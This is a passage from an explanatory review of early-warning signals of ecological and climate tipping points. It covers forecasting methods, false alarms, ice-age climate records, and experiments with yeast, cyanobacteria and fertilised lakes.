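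*Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* (Brock and Carpenter, 2012) uses the data to estimate the system's pull towards its stable state and the strength of its noise separately, without choosing an equation. This can help distinguish a loss of stability from a change in the noise, but the estimates become very uncertain near the transition, when they matter most.

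An analyst can also use a model of the fold to forecast the tipping point from the trend in recovery rate. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate is proportional to the remaining distance to it. In the fold example, the recovery rates at μ = 1 and μ = 0.25 are 2 and 1, so their squares are 4 and 1, and a straight line through the squares reaches zero at the fold, μ = 0. A straight line through the rates themselves reaches zero only at μ = −0.5, after the system has tipped. Using a straight line through the rates would be right for a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state gives way to oscillations, so the analyst has to know which type of bifurcation is coming.

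Du Plessis and colleagues list other ways such a forecast can fail. The outside pressure may speed up or reverse, a different direction of the system may become the slowest to recover, or the system may still be too far from the fold for the formula to apply. They also argue that a forecast needs a time limit, because nobody can test a warning that a system will tip at some unspecified date.

### Training a classifier

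With machine learning, researchers don't have to choose an indicator. They simulate many time series, some approaching a bifurcation and some not, and train a neural network to tell them apart. Given a new series, the network estimates the probability that a transition is coming. *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (Bury et al., 2021) uses this approach.

According to Du Plessis and colleagues, such classifiers can pick up patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. They can detect more transitions with fewer false positives, and may detect them earlier. These advantages are most reliable on series that resemble the training data. On unfamiliar series the classifiers remain prone to false positives, so examples of harmless changes, such as a change of satellites, matter as much in the training set as bifurcations, because the network needs to see such changes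 to learn that they are harmless.

Researchers normally remove the trend from the data before calculating the older indicators, but a classifier may do better with the trend left in when conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. A classifier's output can also be hard to interpret, because some classifiers give a transition a probability of 1 well before the system tips, when the outside pressure could still reverse and prevent it.

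Researchers have recently tried to extend these networks to more kinds of cases. *Echoes Before Collapse* (2025) applies deep learning to flickering. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) concerns networks that adapt, without retraining, to examples supplied with the new series. Du Plessis and colleagues report that in-context learning has let networks trained only on bifurcations predict noise-induced and rate-induced tipping reasonably well. Other new networks estimate the distance or time left before tipping, which would give a lake manager more information than a probability alone.

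## When does the theory predict no warning, or a false one?

Early-warning signals measure a loss of stability, so they can miss a transition that happens for another reason. They can also appear when stability falls but no jump follows, or when only the noise has changed.

### Tipping by chance

An unlucky run of random pushes can carry a system over the hilltop between two valleys while its own valley is still there. The physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out in 1940 how long this takes on average when the noise is weak:

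mean waiting time ≈ 2π/√(k₁k₂) × exp(2H/σ²)

H is the height of the hilltop above the valley floor, σ is the strength of the noise, and k₁ and k₂ measure how sharply the landscape curves at the floor and at the top. In the fold example, dx/dt = μ − x², H is (4/3)μ^(3/2) and both curvatures are 2√μ, so

mean waiting time ≈ (π/√μ) × exp(8μ^(3/2)/(3σ²))

The table uses σ = 0.1, as before.

| μ | Recovery rate | Mean waiting time |
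|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 2 × 10⁸ |
| 0.09 | 0.6 | 14,000 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 130 |

The recovery rate falls by 60% over this range, while the waiting time falls by a factor of more than ten trillion. A system that was practically safe from chance tipping becomes likely to tip soon, even though it has not yet reached the fold.

The system is more likely to reach the fold if μ falls quickly. If μ falls by 0.0001 per time unit, the formula implies that half of such systems tip before μ reaches 0.044, and almost none reach the fold. The lag-1 autocorrelation at μ = 0.044 is only about 0.66, so someone waiting for a value close to 1 would wait too long. If μ falls ten times as fast, a little under half reach the fold, though the formula is rough so close to it. In both cases the autocorrelation rises first, so the warning is real even though noise triggers the transition.

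The theory predicts no warning when the noise is strong and stability never changes. At μ = 0.25, noise of strength 0.3 cuts the mean waiting time before a jump to about 255 time units. The recovery rate stays at 1 throughout, so neither variance nor autocorrelation should trend upward before the jump. The chance of tipping in the next time unit also stays the same however long the system has already lasted.

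### The abrupt warmings of the last ice age

Researchers have argued for more than a decade over whether the Dansgaard-Oeschger events, a series of abrupt climate changes during the last ice age, were of this kind. Greenland repeatedly warmed by 5 to 16.5 °C, typically within a few decades, then cooled gradually before a rapid return to cold. The ratio of oxygen isotopes in ice cores, which reflects temperature, shows 22 such cycles between about 60,000 and 11,700 years ago.

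The 2008 study that found rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt climate changes included one of these warmings. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, examined many more in a high-resolution ice core and found no significant rise in variance and autocorrelation before any of them. They concluded that random fluctuations caused the jumps and that early detection of future jumps "might be wishful thinking". The times between the events supported this because they followed an exponential distribution, as they would if a jump were equally likely at any time.

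Ditlevsen and Johnsen also objected to the 2008 study's method. When noise is constant, variance and autocorrelation rise together near a bifurcation, so they argued that a rise in only one is not evidence of an approaching tipping point. Requiring both to rise would prevent some false alarms, but it is too strict in general because it would miss the real slowing in Bury and colleagues' simulated fish population.

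Other researchers then looked for weaker signals. *Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues, 2011) pooled the warmings and found weak signals in the set as a whole, which it took as support for a bifurcation. *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials* (2015) used wavelets, which separate fast fluctuations from slow ones, and found significant signals before individual warmings, but still concluded that the warmings were partly noise-induced.

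Mitsui and Boers (2024), in *Statistical precursor signals for Dansgaard–Oeschger cooling transitions*, studied the abrupt coolings that end the warm phases. They examined 12 warm phases longer than 1,000 years, using six records from three ice cores. They called a signal robust if the upward trend was significant in more than half of 30 combinations of smoothing and window length. Eight of the 12 phases had at least one robust signal, but only four did when they removed the "rebound events", brief warmings that often come shortly before the final cooling. Much of the signal therefore came from rebound events, and it isn't clear that these reflect slower recovery.

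There had been no direct test, because nobody can go back and disturb the ice-age climate. Lohmann (2025), in *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, used volcanic eruptions as the disturbance. An eruption cools the climate for a while, and although individual eruptions differ, the average of many is fairly constant. Lohmann divided each cold and warm phase into thirds and compared the average response to eruptions in each third. The analysis used 526 eruptions from cold phases, 220 from warm phases and eight measurements from one ice core.

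Before the warmings, the response was the same in all three thirds. Before the coolings, three of the eight measurements (oxygen isotopes, dust and sodium) responded more strongly in the last third, and the response lasted about two years longer. The variance of almost all the measurements rose before both kinds of transition. The exception was dust before the coolings, which recovered more slowly but did not rise in variance.

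Part of the rise in variance before the warmings could come from the ice itself. Snow accumulated faster as the cold phases went on, and thicker annual layers blur the record less. Lohmann estimates that this effect alone could raise the variance by up to 8%. In the warm phases accumulation fell, which should have reduced the variance by up to 22%, so the rise found there is harder to explain this way.

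The case for a warning is therefore stronger for the coolings than for the warmings. Boers and Rypdal had each reported signals before the warmings, but they and a colleague later judged the signals inconclusive (Hummel, Boers and Rypdal, 2025, *Inconclusive early warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events across Greenland ice cores*).

Even so, Ditlevsen and Johnsen go too far in concluding from the lack of a signal that noise caused the warmings. Other stable directions can mask a signal, and rate-induced tipping might not produce one. Lohmann points to earlier evidence that the warmings were predictable well in advance, which would be impossible if they happened purely by chance. Volcanic eruptions may also have triggered some of them before the cold state had fully lost its stability.

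The two explanations can also overlap. In one of the models that Mitsui and Boers simulated, a slow variable makes the climate less stable over the course of each cycle, and noise tips it before it reaches any bifurcation. Variance and autocorrelation still rise before the tipping.

### Tipping because conditions change too fast

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, give a simple example of rate-induced tipping:

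dx/dt = (x + rt)² − μ

If the conditions stopped changing when rt reached a value s, there would be a stable state at x = −s − √μ and a hilltop at x = −s + √μ. The recovery rate and the distance between these two points are both 2√μ, whatever s is. The valley moves at speed r without changing shape.

To see whether the system can keep up, let y = x + rt be its position relative to the moving landscape. Then

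dy/dt = y² − (μ − r)

This is the fold example with its sign reversed and μ − r in place of μ. If r is less than μ, the system can follow the valley at a constant distance, staying at y = −√(μ − r). If r is greater than μ, no such position exists and the system runs away. With μ = 1, a system that starts in its stable state keeps up indefinitely at r = 0.9, but at r = 1.1 it escapes to infinity after about 9 time units.

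Linearisation overestimates the critical speed fourfold here. If the recovery rate stayed at 2√μ everywhere, the system would trail the stable state by r/(2√μ) and wouldn't reach the hilltop until r was 4μ. It actually tips at r = μ because the pull towards the stable state weakens with distance. Ashwin and colleagues also show that a system already displaced towards the hilltop tips at a lower speed. With μ = 1, starting at y = 0.5 lowers the critical speed from 1 to 0.75.

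A researcher who held conditions fixed and timed the system's recovery would find the same rate every time, and so get no warning. Fluctuations measured while conditions are changing are more informative, because they die away at a rate of 2√(μ − r). With μ = 1, if r slowly increases from 0 to 0.75 and then 0.96, this rate falls from 2 to 1 to 0.4, and variance and autocorrelation rise exactly as they do before an ordinary fold. Dakos and colleagues, citing Ritchie and Sieber (2016), likewise say that rate-induced tipping could show early warning. But the warning depends on r increasing gradually. If r jumps from 0 to 1.1, the system has only those 9 time units left, too few to establish a trend.

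A sudden step in the conditions is the extreme case. If μ in the ordinary fold example drops from 1 to −0.1 overnight, the system tips, even though its recovery rate was 2 and its fluctuations showed no trend before the drop. Only someone who knew what would cause the step, such as a planned sewage outlet, could have predicted the transition.

Mitsui and Boers simulated a less extreme version with a simple model of the Atlantic's circulation. When the driver took 210 time units to reach the fold, both indicators rose significantly. When it took 21 units, neither did, because the state was changing faster than the system could settle. They suggest this is one reason they found no robust signals in warm phases shorter than about 1,500 years.

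### Systems that never settle

The basic theory assumes a system that would come to rest if the noise stopped. A chaotic system would instead keep moving irregularly within a bounded region, called a chaotic attractor. Small disturbances to its path grow rapidly even when the attractor as a whole is stable, so there is no simple recovery rate that could fall to zero.

In 2010, Hastings and Wysham examined such systems by simulating several ecological models with many variables. They found no clear, reliable change in variance or skewness before switches between chaotic regimes, as Evers, Borsboom and colleagues (2024) recount in *Early warning signals of complex critical transitions in deterministic dynamics*. Carpenter and Brock did find strong signals in a similar model, but they looked at spatial patterns across the whole system, whereas Hastings and Wysham had looked at individual patches.

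Evers and colleagues tested a wider range of signals on 16 transitions in a noise-free model of four competing species. Because the indicators fluctuate in a chaotic system even when conditions are constant, the team compared runs that approached a transition with runs that did not. The signals performed well for most transitions, but they reflected changes in the attractor rather than critical slowing down. As the control parameter changed, the attractor changed size, shape or position, the strengths of its frequencies shifted, or the system spent more time in some parts of it.

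Chaos removes the general reason to expect a warning, though one may still occur. Evers and colleagues found no signature common to all the transitions, so an analyst would need to know in advance which change to look for.

### Slowing down without a jump

False alarms arise even when an indicator correctly detects slower recovery. Kéfi and colleagues showed in 2013 that the signals also occur before smooth transitions, a finding that Dakos and colleagues count among the main limits of the method. A transcritical bifurcation is one example, but a system can slow down without any bifurcation:

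dx/dt = p − 0.1x − x³

This system has exactly one stable state for every value of p. As p rises from −1.1 to −0.175 to 0, the state x moves from −1 to −0.5 to 0, and the recovery rate falls from 3.1 to 0.85 to 0.1. Lag-1 autocorrelation at a spacing of 1 rises from 0.05 to 0.43 to 0.90, as convincing a signal as any in the fold example, but x never jumps. If p keeps rising, x keeps rising smoothly and recovery speeds up again, and if p goes back, x returns along the same path.

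A lake with one stable state and a steep response to nutrients could behave like this. The alarm would still be useful to a manager, because the lake is most sensitive to nutrients where it recovers most slowly. The manager would be wrong only to expect a jump and hysteresis. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show early-warning signals although they have no critical transitions.

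Changes in the weather can also produce a false warning. Requiring variance and autocorrelation to rise together guards against false warnings from stronger noise, but not from the more persistent noise that Morr and Boers studied.

A window that includes the transition can produce a false signal. If a jump of size 1 falls in the middle of a window, it adds 0.25 to the variance, a hundred times the variance of the fold example at μ = 1. *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* (2025) shows that detrending does not fully solve this problem because it handles sudden changes poorly. It also reports that earlier studies did not always make sure their windows ended before the transition.

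### The prosecutor's fallacy

Cutting the record off before the jump doesn't remove the bias if researchers chose the record because it contains a jump. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this problem with a mistake made in court. In *People v. Collins*, an expert witness put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description at less than one in 12 million, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. Even when an innocent person is unlikely to match, the chance that a matching person is innocent can still be large, because several people in a large population might match.

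A chance collapse is similarly unlikely in any one system at any one time, but a researcher who searches a long history for collapses will pick out the cases where one happened.

Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold. They kept all conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching and no signal should have appeared. Over 50,000 time units, 266 populations collapsed by chance. For each one, they calculated Kendall's tau for variance and autocorrelation, using only data from before the collapse, while the population was still above the threshold. Many of these populations had much stronger upward trends in these statistics than other runs of the same model. A model with different equations gave the same result.

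The reason is that a population usually reaches its threshold through a quick run of losses, rather than by drifting there slowly against a steady pull back to equilibrium. The last observations before a collapse therefore lie unusually far from the average, which raises the variance, and each resembles the one before, which raises the autocorrelation.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that these warnings were wrong even though the populations did collapse. A collapse was still unlikely at the moment of the forecast, because the pull back to equilibrium was as strong as ever. Most populations that wander that far return, but researchers who study only collapses never see the ones that do. Researchers also can't simply cut the final excursion out of a real record, because they don't know where the equilibrium was, and the equilibrium moves in a system that really is approaching a fold.

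Fitting a model of an approaching fold worked better: it detected no approach in any of the 266 populations, because a brief excursion doesn't look much like a steady loss of stability. Boettiger and Hastings warn, however, that the bias may still affect this method. They also found in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) that common indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions.

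The ice-age studies have the same weakness, because every phase they analyse ended in a transition. Random surrogates don't remove it, since they imitate an ordinary stretch of record, not one that happened to end in a jump. Experiments with replicates can avoid it by following a full set of systems, including those that don't tip, and *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* recommends the same for field monitoring.

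### Why most alarms may be false anyway

A low base rate can make most alarms false even if researchers have measured the error rates fairly. In the earlier example of 1,000 lakes, of which 5% turned turbid, about 30% of alarms were true at a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If the specificity drops to 80%, the false positives double from 95 to 190, and only 40 of the 230 alarms, about 17%, are true.

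The calculation is easier to adapt when written as odds. Before the alarm, the odds of tipping are 1 to 19. An alarm multiplies them by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.8/0.2 = 4, which gives 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. In a published test where half the records end in a transition, 80% of the same indicator's alarms would be correct, so it could do well in the test and still give mostly false alarms in the field.

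At a base rate of 5%, an alarm would have to multiply the odds of a transition by more than 19 for most alarms to be true. With a sensitivity of 80%, this requires a specificity of about 96%. If two fully independent indicators each multiplied the odds by 4, alarms from both would raise the odds to 16 to 19, a probability of 46%. Variance and autocorrelation together would raise the odds less, because both are calculated from the same fluctuations and one chance excursion can raise both.

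An alarm that is right 17% of the time may still be worth acting on. If a precaution reliably prevents the transition, it is worth taking on average when the transition would do more than about six times as much harm as the precaution. Cutting a lake's nutrient supply might pass that test, since it has other benefits, but closing a fishery on the same evidence might not.

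## Do the signals appear when a transition is caused on purpose?

An experimenter can push some populations towards collapse, leave others alone and keep the data from all of them. This avoids the prosecutor's fallacy, and the undisturbed populations show how often the signals appear when no collapse is approaching.

### Water fleas, cyanobacteria and yeast

Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, kept water fleas in the laboratory and gradually reduced the food of some populations. Four indicators of slowing gave a warning as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before the tipping point. Populations on constant food showed no such warning. The tipping point was a transcritical bifurcation, where deaths come to exceed births, so the experiment confirmed the slowing but did not show that it precedes a jump. The warnings were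 harder to interpret without the constant-food populations as a baseline, because population sizes were still settling when the food reductions began.

Veraart and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, measured recovery directly, as Wissel had proposed. They grew cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic bacteria, under light strong enough to harm them. Cells in a dense culture shade one another. If the culture thins, each cell gets more light and suffers more damage, so the population collapses above a critical light level. As they turned up the light, they repeatedly diluted the culture slightly and timed its regrowth. Recovery slowed over a wide range of light levels, and the autocorrelation of the culture's small natural fluctuations rose too. Veraart and colleagues concluded that chance makes the timing of a collapse unpredictable,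 but that such measurements could rank systems from robust to fragile.

Lei Dai and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked with yeast, which feeds cooperatively. Each cell secretes an enzyme that breaks down sucrose, as MIT News explains. The sucrose is broken down outside the cell, so neighbours share the product and a sparse population starves. Every day the team moved a small part of each culture into fresh medium. A higher dilution factor carries over fewer cells, so it acts like a higher death rate. Their conference abstract, *Critical slowing down provides advance warning of population collapse*, reports that they located the fold experimentally and that fluctuations became larger and slower near it. They also shocked the yeast with salt, and Physics World reports that populations took longer to recover at higher dilutions.

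In *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015) drove yeast to collapse by raising the dilution factor in one experiment and cutting the sucrose in another. In both, they measured the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and the autocorrelation time (the time autocorrelation takes to fall to 37%).

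| | Rising dilution | Falling sucrose |
|---|---|---|
| Daily change | +10% | −20% |
| Estimated day of tipping | 16 | 20 |
| Kendall's tau, coefficient of variation | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Kendall's tau, autocorrelation time | 0.27 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |

In cultures under rising dilution, both indicators were clearly higher at least three days before the tipping point. That is about 30 yeast generations, because the cells must multiply roughly a thousandfold each day to offset the dilution. Cultures under constant conditions showed no trend.

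The evidence is stronger for variation than for autocorrelation, whose trend was not significant under either pressure. This may be partly because each daily estimate came from only 20 populations. When Dai and colleagues instead held conditions fixed at various distances from the fold, both indicators were higher closer to it.

The experimenters calculated the indicators across the 20 populations on each day, which a fishery manager with only one population can't do. Conditions in the control groups also stayed constant, so the experiment shows that the signals distinguish deterioration from no change, but not that they distinguish an approaching collapse from a harmless change. Testing that would require another control group whose conditions change just as fast but don't lead to collapse.

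### Two pressures at once

In the simplest fold example, the recovery rate and the distance from the stable state to the hilltop are both 2√μ, so slower recovery always means a smaller margin of safety. Dai and colleagues measured both quantities in yeast and found that the relationship between them depends on which pressure is applied. For the same loss of distance, recovery slowed more under rising dilution than under falling sucrose, which explains why dilution produced stronger signals. Salt, a third pressure, was in between.

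Disturbing the system can also measure its distance to the hilltop between the two basins. *Phenotypic states become increasingly sensitive to perturbations near a bifurcation* applied eight different shocks, including heat, salt and ethanol, to cells with an engineered genetic switch. At each dose of the chemical controlling the switch, a single boundary between the basins fitted the share of cells that switched under each of the eight shocks.

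Each yeast experiment changed only one pressure at a time. Dai and colleagues used a model to test what happens when one pressure worsens while another eases. They reduced the maximum population that the food could support and also lowered the dilution factor. With their settings, the loss of cells needed to wipe out the population falls from about 80,000 to 34,000 per microlitre, but the recovery rate rises from about 0.45 to 0.82 per day. The warning signals therefore fade even though the population is easier to wipe out. Dai and colleagues compare this to a wild species that keeps losing habitat while people kill fewer of the animals.

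Whether the fading signal is misleading depends on the kind of shock. In the same calculation, the population can survive losing 86% of its cells at the start and 96% at the end, so it has become safer against any shock that kills a fixed share of the population. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a ratio may be the better measure of safety when disturbances are proportional to population size.

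Other models also lack the link between slow recovery and an approaching transition. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes work by Titus and Watson in which a slow change squeezes the basin of attraction instead of flattening it. Recovery then speeds up before the transition, and variance and autocorrelation fall.

### Adding bass to a lake

Whole lakes are harder to control than cultures, but they include weather, many species and the mixing of water. *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss* (Pace, 2017) describes how a group of American ecologists pushed lakes towards a shift by adding either top predators or nutrients.

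Carpenter et al. (2011) gradually added largemouth bass, a predator, to Peter Lake over three years and monitored the adjacent Paul Lake, which they left alone. Small fish such as pumpkinseed sunfish dominated Peter Lake at first. According to an essay published by SciLifeLab (2023), the added bass set off a feedback in which adult bass keep sunfish numbers down. Young bass then face less competition, so more of them grow into adults and keep the sunfish down further. When sunfish are abundant, the same feedback favours them.

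Warnings appeared in Peter Lake more than a year before the shift was complete, while no comparable warning appeared in Paul Lake. One warning came from testing chlorophyll concentrations for conditional heteroskedasticity, the tendency of large fluctuations to follow other large ones. Chlorophyll is the green pigment in algae, and its concentration responds to changes among the fish through the food chain.

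A year somewhat overstates the lead time. It includes a winter without sampling, and it is measured to the end of the shift rather than to the tipping point, so the food web may already have been reorganising when some of the warnings appeared. The experiment also had only one lake of each kind, so it can't show how often such warnings would fail.

The warning also depended on what was measured. Ryan Batt, who analysed the lake's oxygen data, recorded the day each variable first gave an alarm. Simple measurements such as chlorophyll and oxygen gave early signals, but net ecosystem production, the lake's photosynthesis minus its respiration, was a terrible indicator (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2013). Batt learned this after two and a half years of analysis, but a manager would have to choose the measurements in advance.

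### Fertilising lakes

Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, report on nutrient experiments covering six lake-years, each one lake fertilised over one summer. They tracked the standard deviation and autocorrelation of algal pigments and dissolved oxygen. Cyanobacteria bloomed in five of the six lake-years, and more warnings preceded larger blooms.

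This conference abstract reports that at least one indicator gave a warning before all but one of the peaks, between 1 and 61 days ahead. The later journal article, *Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments*, reports warnings before every peak, between 1 and 57 days ahead. Both ranges are too wide for a manager to rely on, because two months might be enough to reduce the nutrient supply but one day is barely enough to close a beach.

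Counting a warning from any one indicator as a success also makes success easier. If six independent indicators each had a 10% chance of a false alarm over a summer, at least one would give a false alarm in 47% of summers. The single lake-year without a bloom is far too little data to estimate the real false-alarm rate.

Wilkinson and colleagues used a method called quickest detection to decide when an indicator had risen enough. It compares the fertilised lake with an unfertilised one and accumulates evidence day by day. In one common form, the analyst adds 1 to yesterday's total, then multiplies the sum by the probability of today's value if the lake has changed divided by its probability if it hasn't. If every value is twice as probable under a change, the total goes 2, 6, 14, 30, 62, and an alarm set at 50 goes off on the fifth day. If every value is half as probable, the total stays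 below 1. The method suits live monitoring because it accounts for repeated testing, but it needs a comparison lake with the same weather.

Results for spatial signals conflict. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, found that spatial variance and correlation rose before an induced bloom but not in an unfertilised lake. Buelo, Pace and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics*, found that spatial signals varied greatly between sampling dates and overlapped heavily between the fertilised and unfertilised lakes. In the same experiment, the standard deviation over time of several variables rose before the bloom.

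### Stopping the nutrients when the alarm goes off

*Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017), by Michael Pace and colleagues, tested whether someone could act on a warning in time, whereas the experiments above tested only whether one appeared. The team gradually fertilised one lake, planning to stop once the indicators passed preset limits. They fertilised a second lake throughout and left a third unfertilised.

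When the indicators passed the limits, the team stopped adding nutrients. Algal pigments, oxygen saturation and pH, all of which rise during a bloom, then fell quickly to levels similar to those in the unfertilised lake. The lake that continued to receive nutrients had a large bloom. Pace told the University of Virginia that the system had detected warnings more than two weeks before the bloom.

The team fixed the rule in advance and applied it to data as they arrived, so they lacked the hindsight that helps most tests of early-warning signals. This makes the experiment the most realistic of the group, and its result is encouraging. But it was a single trial, and the bloom and the recovery happened in different lakes. Fertilising a lake doesn't always produce a bloom, as the sixth lake-year showed. Pace and colleagues also describe the outcome as the reversal of a bloom, so algae had evidently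 begun to multiply by the time the team stopped adding nutrients.

The experiment used three lakes, which left none for testing a simpler rule, such as stopping the nutrients when chlorophyll reached a fixed level. The average amount of algae usually rises as a lake receives more nutrients, so a simpler rule might have led the researchers to stop at about the same time. The experiment therefore supports monitoring a lake and responding quickly, but it doesn't show that variance and autocorrelation add anything to measuring the amount of algae.

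The quick recovery also raises doubts about whether the lake was approaching a fold. Hysteresis should keep a lake turbid once it has passed a fold, but this one cleared promptly, as a lake with only one stable state would. It might also have stopped short of the fold, or nutrients might have dropped far enough to remove the turbid state. The experiment can't distinguish between these three explanations.

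In *Measuring resilience and stability with dissolved oxygen and pH data*, Pace and Carpenter have since looked for two states in data from five years of fertilisation experiments. They fitted curves to daily oxygen and pH and derived separate basins for low and high amounts of algae, with a threshold between them. The method located the basins and threshold poorly in experiments where oxygen and pH changed only modestly or briefly. Hysteresis would be more convincing evidence of two states than a threshold inferred from fitted curves.

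The researchers also had an unusually easy remedy, because they were adding the nutrients themselves and could stop overnight. Nobody can stop farm runoff that quickly, and Lake Veluwe took 17 years to clear completely after the authorities cut its phosphorus load. Pace and colleagues recommend keeping excess nutrients out of lakes as the safer approach.

### What the experimenters knew and managers don't

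The experimenters knew that a transition was likely because they were causing it. Blooms occurred in five of six lake-years, a base rate of 83%. At that rate, about 95% of the alarms from an indicator with 80% sensitivity and specificity would be correct, compared with 17% at a base rate of 5%.

Buelo and colleagues addressed part of this problem by combining experiments with and without added nutrients. Temporal signals had a higher rate of true positives before blooms than of false positives when no bloom was near. This is the right comparison, but the signals' practical value depends on the ratio of the two rates.

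The experimenters also chose one pressure and increased it steadily, while a real lake may receive more nutrients, warm up and lose fish in the same decade. They also sampled far more often than most monitoring programmes do. In some of the nutrient experiments, sensors took readings every five minutes and the team calculated indicators over 28 days. Daily sampling gives 28 observations in that time and fortnightly sampling gives two, so a fortnightly programme would need about a year to collect 28. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) reports much less convincing signals in records from lakes that nobody manipulated.

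## How often are the warnings right in field records?

Most published studies report that the warnings worked. In a 2024 review of 229 papers, Dakos and colleagues found that 67.8% reported success, 3.4% failure, 24.7% mixed results and 4.8% inconclusive results.

Dakos and colleagues call this "impressively positive" but interpret it cautiously. Many of the papers studied simple systems or controlled laboratory conditions. Most examined transitions that the researchers already knew had happened, which invites the prosecutor's fallacy. Journals are also more likely to publish positive results, so failed attempts are probably missing from the count. The papers used different statistical tests and significance levels, and nobody knows how often researchers chose a test because it gave the result they wanted.

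A paper counted as a success if it identified a warning, even if it looked only at systems that tipped, so the 67.8% is not the chance that an alarm is right.

The papers used 65 indicators, 44 of them only once. They tended to report success with the least-used indicators, but every kind of result with variance, autocorrelation and skewness. Dakos and colleagues suggest that researchers design some of the rarer indicators for one system, which may make them work better there. Selective publication would produce the same pattern, because a new indicator that failed its first trial would rarely be published.

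### Scoring every record

A fairer approach is to apply the same rules to a large set of records and count every hit and miss. *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?* (Burthe, Henrys and colleagues, 2016) applied this approach to 126 records of 55 kinds of organism, from plankton to seabirds. The records came from Windermere and two neighbouring English lakes, Loch Leven in Scotland and the North Sea, and each covered between 25 and 264 years.

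They smoothed each record and marked its turning points, where the trend changed between rising, falling and flat. They then checked whether variance or autocorrelation had changed in the ten years before each turning point. The table shows how the cases divided.

| | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Warning followed by a turning point | 9% | 13% |
| Warning with no turning point | 53% | 47% |
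| Turning point with no warning | 38% | 40% |
| Number of cases | 170 | 152 |

These shares imply that a turning point followed only about 15% of the variance warnings and 21% of the autocorrelation warnings. Each indicator also missed more than three quarters of the turning points.

Burthe and colleagues then tested whether warnings and turning points were linked in time more consistently than chance would explain. Of the 35 records with turning points, two passed, about as many as would pass by chance at the usual 5% significance level. One was for a freshwater alga and the other for pike, both from the south basin of Windermere. The pike warning came 11 years before the turning point, too early to count as a hit in the table.

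These results are poor, but they are weaker evidence against the theory than against applying it to whatever records are available. A turning point need not be a critical transition. A fish population that started growing after a fishing ban would have a turning point, but there is no reason to expect its recovery rate to fall first. Burthe and colleagues defend their choice by pointing out that slowing also precedes some smooth transitions, but a turning point need not involve any loss of stability. In their commentary on the study, *Early warning indicators in aquatic ecosystems*, Allen and Birge also ask whether such changes signify a shift to a new regime.

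Burthe and colleagues also counted one warning when an indicator began to rise and another when a rise levelled off, which probably added false positives. Levelling off made up 76 of the 161 changes in variance. They interpolated 85 of the plankton records to get evenly spaced data, which can distort autocorrelation.

### Shifts that ecologists can explain

*Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues, 2016) avoids the problem of arbitrary turning points by using five lakes with well-documented shifts and a known mechanism behind each: Müggelsee in Germany, Veluwe and Zwemlust in the Netherlands, Washington in the United States and Võrtsjärv in Estonia. It tracks 14 variables expected to take part in the shifts, such as water clarity or the amount of a particular alga. Two of the variables shifted twice,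 which gave 16 records leading up to a shift.

They calculated four indicators for each record: autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness and the strength of slow fluctuations relative to fast ones. At least one indicator moved in the expected direction in 14 of the 16 records. That is slightly worse than chance, because if each indicator were equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, at least one would move in the expected direction in 15 out of 16 records on average.

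Of the 64 trends, 36 (56%) went in the expected direction. Only three were significant in more than half of the comparisons with random surrogates. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in five of the 16 records. Autocorrelation rose in ten records and standard deviation in nine, so if the two were unrelated, we would expect them to rise together in five or six.

Lake Veluwe, whose slow recovery from phosphorus pollution illustrated hysteresis earlier, cleared in the mid-1990s. Gsell and colleagues looked at how much light its water blocked for reasons other than algae, such as stirred-up sediment, and found that all four indicators moved the wrong way before the lake cleared. All four moved the right way in only one record, the total amount of algae in Müggelsee.

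To estimate lead times, the team removed the final years of each record one at a time and repeated the analysis. In 14 records, at least one indicator would have given a warning one to more than ten years ahead. But in 17 instances the expected trend was already present in the first three years of the record, the shortest period analysed, so a manager could not have used it to tell when the danger increased.

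Infrequent sampling may explain some of the failures, because the data were fortnightly or monthly and algae can go through several generations in that time. Gsell told Resource (2017), the magazine of Wageningen University, that daily or hourly measurements might allow gradual progress. Her team found no difference between fortnightly and monthly data, but both may be too infrequent for algae.

Gsell and colleagues had no comparable lakes without a shift, as they acknowledge, so their study can't measure specificity.

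### Adding the lakes that did not tip

O'Brien and colleagues included such lakes in their 2023 study of nine lakes. They treated algae and animal plankton separately, which gave 18 records, and also checked which shifts looked like critical transitions.

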